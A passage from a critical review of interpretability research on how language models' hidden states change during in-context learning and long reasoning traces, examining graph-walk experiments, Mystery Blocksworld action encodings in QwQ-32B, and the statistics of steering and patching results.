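For a ring of 50 words, this gives 87 percent after 100 tokens. A stricter version, in which the word has to appear twice, gives 60 percent. Llama's accuracy followed neither curve. It rose slowly at first, then much faster past a certain length of text. This turning point came later for larger graphs, following a power law. Park and colleagues loosely compared the pattern to percolation, in which links added at random suddenly join up into one large connected network. It isn't obvious why the accuracy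 of a circuit that copies one pair at a time would depend on such a network forming.

The argument doesn't rule out imperfect copying. Both curves assume that a model copies without fail once it has seen a word often enough, but Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads differ in strength and don't behave perfectly. For the 16-word grid, the formula predicts more than 99 percent after 100 tokens, while in Arditi's replication Llama needed about 1,000 tokens to reach 90 percent. On hexagonal grids, Park and colleagues also found that the model generally did worse than the copying curves, which they took as a hint of a different process. However, imperfect copying could also explain that result. Evidence that the model does more than copy would have to show it doing better than the curves, for instance by predicting a link that it has never seen.

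*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reruns the grid task. It likewise treats its copying markers as showing when copying becomes possible, not as an upper limit on what a model could learn about the graph.

Arditi's reply only partly answers the argument. The ablations are direct evidence that copying heads matter, and they are stronger evidence than a mismatch between curves. But the reply does not fit a realistic copying model to the accuracy curve, and it covers only the four-by-four grid, so the slow start, the sudden rise and the power law still need an explanation. The abstract's claim that induction circuits can "fully" explain performance is stronger than the experiments support.

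### Evidence for more than copying

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind and Princeton, looked for behaviour that copying couldn't produce. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, they measured how straight a path the hidden states of the base version of Gemma-2-27B follow from one token to the next. The bend at each token is the angle between the step from the previous token's hidden state to its own and the step from its own to the next token's. A straighter path might make the next token easier to predict, since the model could continue in the same direction.

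On a six-by-six grid of words, paths through the middle layers became straighter as the text grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, and the model increasingly favoured valid neighbours. To test whether the model was copying, Hosseini and colleagues inserted the exact five-word test walk once near the beginning of the text. This changed the scores for valid neighbours by only 0.10 standard deviations, so they inferred that the model wasn't relying on copying alone.

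The test is weaker than it sounds. A six-by-six grid has 60 links, so a walk of about 1,000 steps crosses each one about 17 times on average. One more crossing adds little for a circuit that copies pairs. The result is evidence against recall of whole sequences, but a basic induction circuit doesn't work that way.

A harder version of the task used a hidden grid of 16 positions, each with four words of similar meaning, such as four animals or four foods. At each step, the walk produced one of the current position's four words at random. The researchers kept certain pairs of words out of the text, even though their positions were neighbours. The model still favoured the missing pairs, though less strongly than pairs it had seen, which exact copying can't explain.

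A looser form of copying may explain the result. Olsson and colleagues suggested that in large models induction heads also match words that are merely similar. Suppose the text has contained "cat bread" but never "dog bread". A head that treats "dog" as close enough to "cat" will still predict "bread" after "dog". The words at each position in the experiment were similar in meaning, so such a head could match them in the same way. If this explanation is right, the model predicts unseen pairs using similarities learned in pretraining, without a map of the grid.

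The same study gives a reason to doubt that learning from context always produces the same geometry. In tasks where the model sees a few questions with answers and then answers a new one, such as naming a country's capital, the path through the fixed formatting between question and answer became straighter with each example. The path through the answer did not, even though the analysis included only cases that the model got right, and in riddles it became less straight after eight examples. Hosseini and colleagues didn't alter any hidden states, so even their grid results show only that straightness and good predictions rise together.

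Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) did intervene in *Belief or Circuitry?*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B texts that alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring. When the two used the same 16 words in equal amounts, PCA showed both layouts at once, in separate directions. The researchers argue that copying would have produced a single blurred layout. But copying might also produce both layouts, because mixing in neighbours from both graphs adds both patterns to each word's vector, and PCA could then separate them. The normalised Dirichlet energy, which should fall as a layout forms, rose slightly from 0.785 to 0.828.

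In a patching experiment, Kowalyshyn and colleagues paired a grid text with a ring text that ended in the same word, then pasted the hidden state at that word from the grid run into the ring run. At layer 30 of 32, this moved the model's preference almost entirely from ring neighbours to grid neighbours. The model even favoured grid neighbours whose link to the final word had never occurred in the ring text, which the researchers regard as evidence against pure copying. But the grid text was 1,400 tokens long and would have crossed each of the grid's 24 links dozens of times, so a state taken this late in the network could already have contained an answer copied from that text.

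Their steering result is harder to explain by copying alone. Adding the average difference between grid and ring hidden states to the hidden states for new ring texts produced 45 percent of the full shift towards grid neighbours, compared with 2 percent for a random vector of the same length. The model therefore has a general signal that distinguishes grids from rings and affects its predictions, although this signal had much less effect on individual links missing from the text. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model uses both copying and some representation of the wider structure.

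### By-product or working part?

Arditi's ablations show that a clear grid in the model's representations is not enough for good predictions. Removing the top 32 induction heads lowered accuracy to 0.40 but left the grid visible. Showing that the model doesn't use the grid would require destroying it while leaving the predictions intact. Removing previous-token heads can't do this because the induction heads depend on them, so the grid and the accuracy disappear together.

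In a small test in their appendix, Park and colleagues edited the map directly by changing the first two principal components of the current word's hidden state to match those of another word. On the grid, this raised the probability the model gave to the other word's neighbours from 0.16 to 0.55, whereas a random change raised it only to 0.17. They concluded that the components have some causal role but don't fully explain the model's predictions.

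In the blog post *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, which replicates both sides of the dispute, Ransome (2026) instead deleted the three directions that carried most of the map's layout. This lowered accuracy from 89.4 to 69.5 percent, while deleting three random directions had no effect. Removing 32 copying heads lowered accuracy to 28 percent, and deleting the three directions as well lowered it further to 20 percent, close to guessing.

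The directions in which the map appears therefore affect the model's predictions, but that doesn't mean the model uses them as a map. Words differ strongly along these directions, so they probably help identify the current word, which any method of predicting the next word requires. Three random directions out of 4,096 hold almost no such information, so they are a weak comparison. Induction heads also depend on what previous-token heads have written, and some of that may lie in the same directions, so removing them could also hurt a model that only copies from context.

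*Context Is King* (2026) reports that models easily form a layout of their representations set by the context, but how cleanly they use it depends on their size. It also reports that patching confirms the layout plays a causal role.

Llama's hidden states do come to reflect structure that exists only in the text, but simple copying heads could produce this geometry without the model using the grid as a whole. The geometry may therefore be a by-product of the computation that solves the task. The same doubt applies to hidden states for "attack" averaged over a long reasoning trace, since attention may blend in the block names and other actions that keep appearing next to the word.

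## What changes inside a model during a long reasoning trace?

The researchers controlled every word the model read in the grid experiments. Researchers can't do this with a reasoning trace, because the model writes the text itself and the sentences around "attack" change as it reasons. Kharlapenko and colleagues still averaged a word's hidden states, as Park and colleagues had done with the grids, across the traces that QwQ-32B writes while solving Mystery Blocksworld.

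### Collecting an encoding from a trace

They used the same 300 puzzles as before, in all 15 main namings except the random-string one. Every 200 tokens along a trace, they searched the most recent tokens for mentions of each action. (The main text gives the size of this window as 100 tokens, an appendix as 200.) They pooled 40 traces at a time, aiming for at least ten mentions. A mention consists of the word's own tokens plus the one token before them. They averaged the hidden states h within each mention, then averaged over mentions:

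r(a, N) = (1/|S|) Σ [ (1/|s|) Σ h(i) ]

The inner sum runs over the tokens i in one mention s, and the outer sum runs over the set S of all mentions of action a in naming N. The calculation is repeated for each layer and each point in the trace.

If an action's name is a single token, the extra token before it supplies half of the average, and the model hasn't yet processed the name at that position. The hidden state there may reflect the model's prediction of the next move, or only the kind of sentence it is writing.

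Next comes centring, which subtracts the mean of the four actions in a naming from each of them:

c(a, N) = r(a, N) − ¼ Σ r(b, N)

Here the sum runs over all four actions b. Averaging c(a, N) over the namings gives the cross-naming representation of action a. Kharlapenko and colleagues compared two vectors u and v by their cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

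Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of thousands, and two namings gave these averages:

| Role | Word | Average | Centred | Word | Average | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | attack | (7, 3) | (2, 1) | illuminate | (2, 10) | (1, 2) |
| Put down | succumb | (7, 1) | (2, −1) | silence | (2, 6) | (1, −2) |
| Stack | overcome | (3, 1) | (−2, −1) | distill | (0, 6) | (−1, −2) |
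| Unstack | feast | (3, 3) | (−2, 1) | divest | (0, 10) | (−1, 2) |

"Attack" and "illuminate" both mean picking up, and "silence" means putting down. Before centring, "attack" is closer to "silence" (0.66) than to "illuminate" (0.57), because what the four words of a naming have in common outweighs the differences between them. After centring, the similarity of "attack" to "illuminate" is 0.8, and to "silence" it is 0. The cross-naming representation of picking up is the average of the centred vectors for "attack" and "illuminate", (2, 1) and (1, 2), which is (1.5, 1.5).

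### Convergence by 7,000 tokens

Kharlapenko and colleagues compared the encodings of the "attack" naming at 2,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 10,000 tokens with those of the other namings at every point in their traces. For all but the 2,000-token encodings, similarity rose substantially as the other traces went on, then levelled off at around 7,000 tokens. An action was always more similar to its counterpart under another name than to the other actions. The 2,000-token encodings may differ because they still lack whatever the traces later come to share.

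The levelling off comes in the first half of a typical successful trace, roughly where the model stops examining single actions and starts building chains of them. Because the encoding and the text change together, it is hard to tell whether the model has understood the action better or is only using the word for it in a different kind of sentence.

The researchers also used principal component analysis to plot the action vectors at 7,000 tokens. In deeper layers, vectors for the same action clustered together regardless of what the action was called, and different actions became clearly separated around layers 20 to 30. Because the plot compares layers at only one point in the trace, it shows where in the network the shared encoding appears, but not that the trace produced it.

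When the model solved ordinary Blocksworld puzzles, which use the usual names, its encodings of the actions began with almost no similarity to the mystery encodings from 7,000 tokens, then moved substantially towards them. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that adaptation is a basic part of reasoning and does more than compensate for misleading names. But "pick up" has its usual meaning in these puzzles from the first token. If the shared encoding were simply the idea of lifting a block, the encodings of the ordinary words should have resembled it from the start. It must contain something that the model builds while working on the puzzle, perhaps a sense of what the action makes possible, or only traces of the sentences that people and models write when they try out plans.

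Three other models showed the same trend as QwQ-32B. In Nvidia's Llama Nemotron, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B and the Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, representations moved towards each model's own cross-naming averages, and the shift levelled off at around 7,000 tokens.

### What follows from the arithmetic

In the comparison with cross-naming averages, similarities between different actions became increasingly negative. Kharlapenko and colleagues take this as evidence that the model actively tells the actions apart. But the centred vectors of a naming always add up to zero, so their dot products with any other vector add up to zero too. If the four vectors have equal lengths, the same holds for the cosines:

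matching similarity + sum of the three other similarities = 0

The average similarity between different actions must then be minus one third of the matching similarity. In the example above, "attack" has a similarity of 0.8 with its match and 0, −0.8 and 0 with the other three actions, which average −0.27. For the five properties, which the researchers centred separately, the factor is minus one quarter. Real vectors won't have exactly equal lengths, but the falling line still mostly mirrors the rising line, so it adds little independent evidence.

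The same arithmetic raises a question about the comparison with the "attack" naming, where different actions had an average similarity of about +0.2. Kharlapenko and colleagues attribute this to stacking and unstacking having similar encodings. But if the vectors are centred and equal in length, any extra similarity between those two must be offset elsewhere, and an average of +0.2 would require a matching similarity of −0.6. The matching similarity was in fact higher than the similarity between different actions, so either the lengths differ a great deal or the plotted vectors were not centred in the way the formula describes. The gap between the two lines is therefore more reliable than the height of either.

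Another problem is that the cross-naming averages may include the naming being compared with them. The formula averages over all namings, and the description doesn't mention leaving a naming out before comparing it with the average. If the 14 vectors for picking up had equal lengths and were all at right angles, so that they had nothing in common, each would still have a similarity of 1/√14, or about 0.27, with an average that included it. This artefact would also grow over time, since a naming's encoding at 7,000 tokens is probably more similar to its encoding at 6,000 than to its encoding at 1,000.

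The inflation is smaller when the namings have something in common. If every pair had a similarity of 0.3, each vector would have a similarity of 0.59 to an average that included it and 0.50 to one that didn't. Similarity also rose between the "attack" naming and the others, a comparison that doesn't have this flaw, so self-inclusion can't explain the whole increase. But it makes the size of the effect uncertain in the other reasoning models, for which Kharlapenko and colleagues show only the comparison with averages.

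The number of mentions could also affect measured similarity, because an average over few mentions is noisy and noise pulls cosine similarity towards zero. If two namings had identical underlying encodings of length 1, and single mentions scattered around them with a mean squared distance of 10, averages over 10 mentions would have a similarity of about 1/(1 + 10/10) = 0.5, and averages over 40 about 1/(1 + 10/40) = 0.8. So if the model names actions more often once it starts building plans, measured similarity would rise even if nothing inside the model had changed. Using the same number of mentions at every point would rule this out.

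### Role or grammar?

Even if the convergence is real, it may reflect how many objects each verb takes more than the verb's role in the puzzle. Kharlapenko and colleagues remark that stacking and unstacking, the two-object actions, resemble each other, as one would expect in that case. They don't test this explanation, and the published averages can't rule it out.

To see why, suppose the encodings contained only grammar. In the two-number example, this means keeping the first number of each centred vector, which separates one-object from two-object actions, and setting the second to zero. Now compare this with encodings in which all four roles are equally distinct:

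| Similarity of "attack" to another naming's word for | Grammar only | Four distinct roles |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up | 1 | 1 |
| Putting down | 1 | −⅓ |
| Stacking | −1 | −⅓ |
| Unstacking | −1 | −⅓ |
| Average of the three different actions | −⅓ | −⅓ |

The matching similarity is the same in both columns, and so is the average over different actions. A model that had learned only how many objects each verb takes would produce the same two results as a model that had learned what each verb does. The similarity between picking up and putting down under different names would distinguish the two models.

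Grammar would have to affect the encodings indirectly, because a hidden state depends only on earlier text and the objects come after the verb. When the model writes "feast", it can attend to earlier sentences in which "feast" was followed by "Block C from Block A", and it has to prepare for two blocks to follow again. Averaging over namings removes "feast" and "divest" but not words that appear in every naming, such as "Block", "from" and "object". These shared words could enter the encodings through the mixing of neighbouring words that Arditi described for the grids.

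The PCA plots are evidence against a purely grammatical explanation. Grammar alone would produce two groups of verbs, but Kharlapenko and colleagues describe clear separation between the action types. However, the plots don't measure how much of the similarity comes from the frame and how much from the role. The order of the rules is another surface cue. It is probably the same in every naming, since only the words change, so a model could identify picking up as "the action whose rule comes first" without any understanding of blocks.

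The easiest control is to report similarities separately for each pair of actions, which needs no new traces. A stronger control would keep the words but swap their roles, so that "attack" means putting down and "succumb" means picking up. Both words would still take one object, so grammar couldn't explain it if the late encoding of "attack" moved from the group for picking up to the group for putting down. Shuffling the order of the rules in the same experiment would control for the cue from the list.

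### Controls for wording and position

In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, a study of mathematical reasoning, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) show how such controls can work. They tested whether hidden states reflect the operation a model is carrying out, such as recalling a formula, breaking a problem into parts or doing arithmetic. They collected 500 to 700 correct traces for each combination of model and dataset, then had GPT-5 divide the traces into stretches and assign each stretch one of eight labels. GPT-5's labels matched the majority of human annotators in 64 of 84 sampled stretches, so they contain a fair amount of error.

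The researchers then trained probes to recognise each operation, tested them on stretches held out from training, and compared them with classifiers that used only the words or only the position in the trace. The scores below give the probability that a classifier ranks a random stretch of the target operation above a random stretch of another. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Position only | Words only | Hidden states |
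|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

Wording and position reveal much about which operation a token belongs to, but not everything. The classifier that used words ignored their order, so it was a weak test of grammar. Jeong and colleagues also compared the hidden states of tokens that occur in two different operations. These states were mixed together in early layers and separated by operation in the middle layers. When they blocked attention from the first token of an operation to the 30 tokens before it, the operation's signal at that token weakened. The signal therefore draws on the preceding reasoning, as an in-context representation of "attack" would have to.

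Applying the same design to Mystery Blocksworld would mean blanking out the action names and measuring how well a classifier can identify each action from its position and the surrounding text. A hidden-state probe, tested on namings it hadn't seen, would need to beat that classifier. The classifier should be able to use word order so that the comparison accounts for grammatical cues.

The same word has different hidden states in different operations, so some of the change in the hidden state of "attack" during a trace probably reflects only what the model is doing at the time. Centring subtracts the mean of the four actions, which removes any shift that affects them all equally but not one that affects only some of them. Such a shift could occur if the model mentions "attack" mostly when planning and "feast" mostly when examining the starting position.

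### Phases and topics

Hidden states can also shift before the text contains any new content. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions and asked it to imagine each scene. They then tested whether captions with similar hidden states belonged to images that a separate vision model treats as similar. Agreement was 0.410 for hidden states averaged over 128 generated tokens, compared with 0.184 for those of the prompt. The average also scored higher than the hidden state of any single generated token.

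The comparison supports averaging and shows that the text a model writes can make information about the caption easier to recover than it was in the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that agreement changed in phases as the model moved from a generic opening to repeating the caption, recalling facts and describing the scene. When they inserted the phrase "Let me recall what I know" at the start of a direct answer, agreement rose sharply, although the phrase contains no information about the scene.

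They interpret the rise as a shift into a state of recall. A simpler possible explanation is that the inserted phrase puts the same words at the same position in all 1,024 answers, so hidden states there can differ only because of the captions. Inserting an unrelated phrase of the same length would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, a measured change in hidden states can depend on a stock phrase, and traces for different namings of the block puzzle probably share many stock phrases.

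Some changes are much more selective. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to find a direction that separates true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. Answers to general science questions stayed on the correct side, but answers to questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences switched sides. For those questions, the probe now classified the answer the researchers had labelled false as true.

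Because the general questions came after the same long conversation, length alone can't explain the switch. Kharlapenko and colleagues' study has no comparable control. A suitable control would be ordinary words that recur throughout the traces but have no role in the rules. If their encodings converged across traces as much as those of the actions, the convergence would have little to do with the puzzle. Lampinen and colleagues also warn, based on their results, that a fixed direction in a model's hidden states may not keep its meaning as the context grows. Comparing the encoding of "attack" at 7,000 tokens with its encoding at 500 assumes that directions keep their meaning.

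Context also shifts the representations of some words more than others. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) reports that, across six families of models, these shifts vary with properties such as how concrete a word is, and that shifts in one model help predict those in another. An average over 14 namings could therefore hide some that converge strongly and others that hardly converge. QwQ-32B's accuracy also varies widely between namings, so it would be useful to know whether encodings move furthest for the namings it solves most often.

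### Solved and failed puzzles

QwQ-32B failed most of the puzzles, and the convergence curves combine traces from solved and failed ones, so they don't show whether better convergence goes with success. Comparing the two groups would help, as *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) does. It measures how much hidden states change between consecutive tokens and between consecutive layers, then subtracts the average for incorrect runs from the average for correct ones.

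On school mathematics problems, the hidden states behind right and wrong answers diverge late. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, recorded hidden states just before each numbered step in solutions by Llama 3.1 8B. In the instruction-tuned version, the movement from the first step to the second was almost the same whether or not the final answer was right. A classifier predicting success from the early steps scored 0.63 on average, on the same scale as before, while one using the last steps scored 0.83. A model can therefore follow much the same path through its hidden states for a while and still reach different answers. These solutions have only a handful of steps, so they don't show when a trace of 15,000 tokens would start to go wrong.

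The amount of reasoning can affect whether a model's hidden states move. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) tracks the hidden states of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b during an example game with repeated choices. At high reasoning effort, they moved from the region associated with one option to the region associated with another, while at low effort they stayed near the first. The weights were the same in both cases, but this is a single game, and moving towards a different choice isn't the same as giving a word a new meaning.

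Models can also form clear encodings and still make mistakes. Jeong and colleagues' probes recognised operations in stretches with factual errors almost as well as in comparable stretches without them (0.955 against 0.971), so a model can evidently represent that it is doing arithmetic while getting the sum wrong. In the block puzzle, the distilled Qwen model showed the same upward trend in similarity as QwQ-32B but solved far fewer of the puzzles that used the "attack" naming.

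## Do the changed representations cause better answers?

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested whether QwQ-32B uses the encodings it converges on, which convergence curves can't show. They edited the model's hidden states while it worked on Mystery Blocksworld and counted the puzzles it then solved. In separate experiments, they added late encodings early in the trace, replaced a word's own encoding with the cross-naming one, and subtracted the encodings the model had built.

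### Adding late encodings early

Positive steering starts with vectors taken 7,000 tokens into successful traces, where the encodings have levelled off. The vectors are the centred averages described earlier, either from the naming in use (in-naming) or averaged over all namings (cross-naming). The researchers took the first 2,500 tokens of the model's traces on 100 other puzzles. At every mention of an action or property between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, they mixed the matching vector v into the hidden state h at one layer:

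h′ = s·h + (1 − s)·v, with s = 2/3

They then rescaled h′ to the length of h. After token 2,500, the model continued without interference.

Factoring out s gives h′ = ⅔(h + ½v). Rescaling changes only the length, so the edited state points the same way as h + ½v. The edit adds half of the late, action-specific vector without subtracting the everyday sense of "attack". A strength of the design is that the steered and unsteered runs share their first 2,500 tokens, so a difference in accuracy can't come from what the model had written by then.

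The edit can affect later text only through attention, so an edit at layer 20 can influence a later occurrence of "attack" only from layer 21 upwards.

The headline result, a rise in accuracy from 33 to 43 percent, comes from the "attack" naming alone, at the best of four layers. The average gains over 14 namings, with the layer held fixed, are much smaller. The table gives gains in percentage points with standard errors.

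| Layer (of 64) | In-naming gain | p | Cross-naming gain | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.57 ± 0.84 | 0.042 | 1.79 ± 0.97 | 0.044 |
| 30 | 0.64 ± 1.29 | 0.313 | 1.36 ± 1.20 | 0.139 |
| 40 | 0.57 ± 0.92 | 0.274 | 1.43 ± 0.64 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 0.36 ± 1.01 | 0.365 | 0.93 ± 0.61 | 0.075 |

Each naming had about 100 puzzles, so the largest gain is 25 more puzzles solved out of roughly 1,400, and the smallest is five. Random vectors at layer 20 changed accuracy by −0.36 ± 1.08 points.

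The researchers also tried steering the base model on QwQ-32B's traces and saw no noticeable improvement. But the base model broke down in such long contexts, so we can learn little about the encodings from this attempt.

### Are the gains larger than chance?

Each p-value in the table is the probability of a gain at least that large if steering made no difference on average. The tests are one-tailed, meaning they look only for gains and ignore the possibility of harm. Three of the eight values fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, but running eight tests gives chance eight opportunities. If the tests were independent and steering did nothing, the probability that at least one value would be 0.021 or lower is

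1 − (1 − 0.021)⁸ ≈ 0.16

The standard Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/8 ≈ 0.006, and no result comes close. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction gives a lowest adjusted p-value of about 0.12.

These corrections may be too strict, because the eight tests address nearly the same question. All eight averages are positive, but they share the same unsteered runs, so an unluckily low baseline would raise all of them. A single test chosen in advance would be fairer. The cross-naming gain averaged over the four layers is 1.38 points. Its standard error can't be calculated from the published figures, because it depends on how strongly the results at different layers are correlated. It would be 0.44 if they were independent and 0.86 if they were perfectly correlated, so the p-value could be anywhere from about 0.004 to 0.07. A small real effect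 is plausible, but the published tests don't establish one.

The tests also compare steering with no steering, but a comparison with random vectors is more informative. At layer 20, cross-naming vectors beat random ones by 2.15 points. If the two estimates are independent, this gap has a standard error of about 1.45 and a one-tailed p-value of about 0.08. A paired test on the original data could be more precise because the shared baseline would cancel out.

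Kharlapenko and colleagues also list the best result from layers 20, 30, 40 and 50 for each naming. These best results average 3.9 points for in-naming vectors and 4.0 for cross-naming vectors, compared with 0.8 and 1.4 when all four layers are averaged. Choosing the layer after seeing the results thus added 3.1 and 2.6 points. The researchers suggest that the vectors work at different layers for different namings, but noise could produce the same pattern.

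Suppose steering had no effect and the model had a 25 percent chance of solving each puzzle on each run. Its score on 100 puzzles would vary with a standard deviation of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 100) ≈ 4.3 points

The highest of four independent scores lies, on average, 1.03 standard deviations above their mean. Choosing the best layer would therefore produce an apparent gain of about 4.5 points by chance alone. Repeating the calculation with the actual accuracy of each of the 14 namings gives 4.2 points.

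That is an upper estimate, because some puzzles are reliably easy or reliably hard, which makes scores steadier. For a more realistic estimate, we can multiply the standard errors in the table by √14 to get the standard deviation of gains between namings, which ranges from 2.3 to 4.8 points. Each gain is the difference between two runs. If noise accounts for all of the variation and both runs contribute equally, the noise in one run is 1.6 to 3.4 points, and choosing the best of four layers would then add 1.7 to 3.5 points. The observed 2.6 and 3.1 points lie within this range. One could test whether namings really have preferred layers by choosing each naming's layer on half of the puzzles and measuring the gain on the other half.

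The gardening naming may be an exception. In-naming vectors raised its score by nine points at the best layer, from a baseline of 5 percent. Scores that low vary less by chance, with a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points per run, so this naming would be worth testing again.

Repeated runs matter even though Kharlapenko and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable token and so should produce the same trace every time. In practice, rounding errors depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the trace may then differ. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a small distilled reasoning model under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Across these combinations, the standard deviation of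 its accuracy was about 9 percentage points on the competition problems of AIME 2024 and about 1 point on the larger MATH500 set.

Kharlapenko and colleagues acknowledge that their software is numerically unstable and respond by running many namings. Their standard errors already include this noise, so it adds no further uncertainty to the averages, but it makes the score for any one naming at one layer unreliable. The instability also means that even a meaningless edit gives the model something like a fresh attempt at the puzzle.

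### Why would random vectors help?

In layers 1 to 10, even random vectors raised accuracy. Kharlapenko and colleagues think that noise in these layers disrupts the everyday associations of words like "attack", which would otherwise interfere with the puzzle. This explanation fits the low scores for namings whose words share a theme. If it is right, noise should help little with invented words, which have no everyday associations, but they haven't tested this.

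Steering may instead have improved accuracy by interrupting repetitive loops. Qwen's model card, *QwQ-32B*, advises against greedy decoding because it can cause endless repetition. The steering experiments used greedy decoding and cut traces off at 24,576 tokens. If some unsteered traces got stuck in loops, almost any disturbance might have freed them. Counting the loops in steered and unsteered traces would test this, but the published results include only accuracy.

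Noise might also make the model check its work more often. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that adding random noise to the hidden states of a distilled Llama model noticeably raised the share of its words that were "Wait". It also seemed to them that the model abandoned and revised its line of reasoning more often while remaining coherent, though they didn't measure this.

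In other settings, the effect of random vectors has ranged from large to negligible. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) inserted random vectors into a model's input as if they were extra words. This raised a small base mathematics model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 34 to 62 percent when the model had to work in a chat format it wasn't trained for, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on school mathematics from 86 to 76 percent. In *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026), vectors derived from reasoning raised a vision-language model's average score from 66.6 to 68.3, while random vectors of the same length left it at 66.4. Experimenters therefore have to measure the effect of random vectors separately for each model, layer and task.

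None of these explanations can account for a gain at layer 20 that random vectors don't produce, so the comparison at that layer is more informative than those in early layers, even though its statistics are weak.

### Right vectors, wrong actions

A stricter control assigns real encodings to the wrong actions. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran an exploratory version on some of the namings and layers, for example giving "attack" the vector for stacking. In layers up to about 5, the shuffled vectors helped, as random ones had. Between about layers 5 and 20, they lowered accuracy. From layer 30 onwards, they helped about as much as correctly matched in-naming vectors.

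The harm in the middle layers supports the idea that the model uses role-specific information there, since matched vectors at layer 20 gave one of the largest average gains. The results in later layers count against it. The researchers suggest that the vectors for different actions share structure, so even the wrong one can help. But centring has already removed anything common to all four, so at most some of them still share features, such as the number of objects a verb takes. Centring also makes the three wrong vectors average to −⅓ of the right one, so on average shuffling pushes the encoding of "attack" slightly away from its proper role.

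Part of the answer may be that there was little gain to match. Over the full set of namings, in-naming vectors at layers 30 to 50 raised accuracy by at most 0.64 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Cross-naming vectors at layer 40 produced the late-layer gain worth checking, 1.43 points, but the researchers report no shuffled control for it.

They take the larger gains from cross-naming vectors as a sign that these vectors capture the puzzle's abstract structure. But the advantage over in-naming vectors is less than a point at each layer, and a cross-naming vector contains less noise because it averages over many more traces. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that vectors from 5 to 30 examples varied so much that real differences between prompt types disappeared. The in-naming vectors were meant to come from 40 solved puzzles out of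 200, but at 5 percent accuracy the model would solve only about ten.

Cross-naming vectors are also shorter, because averaging cancels whatever differs between namings. If the vectors for picking up had length 1 and every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.3, the average of 14 would have length 0.59. Cross-naming steering may do better partly because shorter vectors disturb the model less. The random vectors were as long as the in-naming ones, so they don't control for this difference in length.

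### Replacing a word's own encoding

In the patching experiment, Kharlapenko and colleagues replaced the hidden states of action and property words outright between tokens 2,000 and 4,000, in every layer up to a chosen one. The replacement for action a was

symbolic(a) = m + s·c(a)

where c(a) is the cross-naming vector, m is a mean over actions (or properties), and s is 10 or 20. They compared this with a run in which they assigned the same replacements to the wrong words. The correct assignment gave higher accuracy at both values of s, so some information about each action's role does survive without the word's own encoding, and the model can use it.

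However, the model kept "reasonable accuracy" even when the researchers replaced the representations of all the actions with a single vector, which removed every difference between picking up and putting down at the patched positions. The model could still use the rules in the prompt, the unpatched words around each action and everything it wrote after token 4,000. It evidently doesn't need distinct encodings of the actions in this stretch of the trace to stay reasonably accurate.

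The single vector would also have been a more neutral baseline than the shuffled one. A shuffled run gives the model false information, as if "attack" meant putting down, so a gap between correct and shuffled replacements could mean that the correct ones help, the wrong ones harm, or both. According to the abstract, cross-naming encodings can replace the originals "with minimal performance loss". Judging that claim requires the accuracy of unpatched runs, but the paper reports only the gap from the shuffled control.

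Another difficulty is that the replacements may be hidden states the model would never produce by itself, although the researchers describe them as designed to stay close to its normal ones. If m is an ordinary average hidden state, multiplying by 10 or 20 greatly exaggerates the differences between actions. If the researchers' description is taken literally, m is the mean of centred vectors, which is zero, so the replacement would lack everything that the four actions normally have in common.

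### Subtracting what the model has built

Kharlapenko and colleagues used negative steering to test whether the model needs the new encodings. They subtracted the in-naming vectors from the hidden states of the matching words between tokens 2,000 and 4,000. The vectors came from 4,000 tokens into the trace, where the encodings have nearly converged. In the control, they subtracted the same vectors from the wrong words. Accuracy was 2.3 ± 0.99 points lower than in the control when they edited layers 10 to 20, and 2.9 ± 1.06 points lower when they edited layers 10 to 30.

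If the margins are standard errors over 14 namings, this is the strongest statistical result of the three experiments. The larger difference is 2.7 times its standard error, and its one-tailed p-value of about 0.009 remains significant after correction for the two settings. Average accuracy is about 25 percent, so a loss of 2.9 points would be roughly one in nine of the puzzles otherwise solved.

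The evidence that the two conditions differ is stronger than the evidence for how much harm the edit does. The three wrong vectors average to −⅓ of the right one, so subtracting a wrong vector adds, on average, a third of the right one. The control may therefore slightly reinforce the encoding that the main condition removes, which would widen the gap. It also introduces misleading information about other actions, which would lower the control's accuracy and narrow the gap. Reporting both conditions against unedited runs would make the loss easier to interpret.

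Even so, subtraction is better evidence than positive steering that the encodings help. The model did worse when the correct action-specific component was subtracted than when it was given a disturbance built from the same vectors.

### A head start is not the whole contribution

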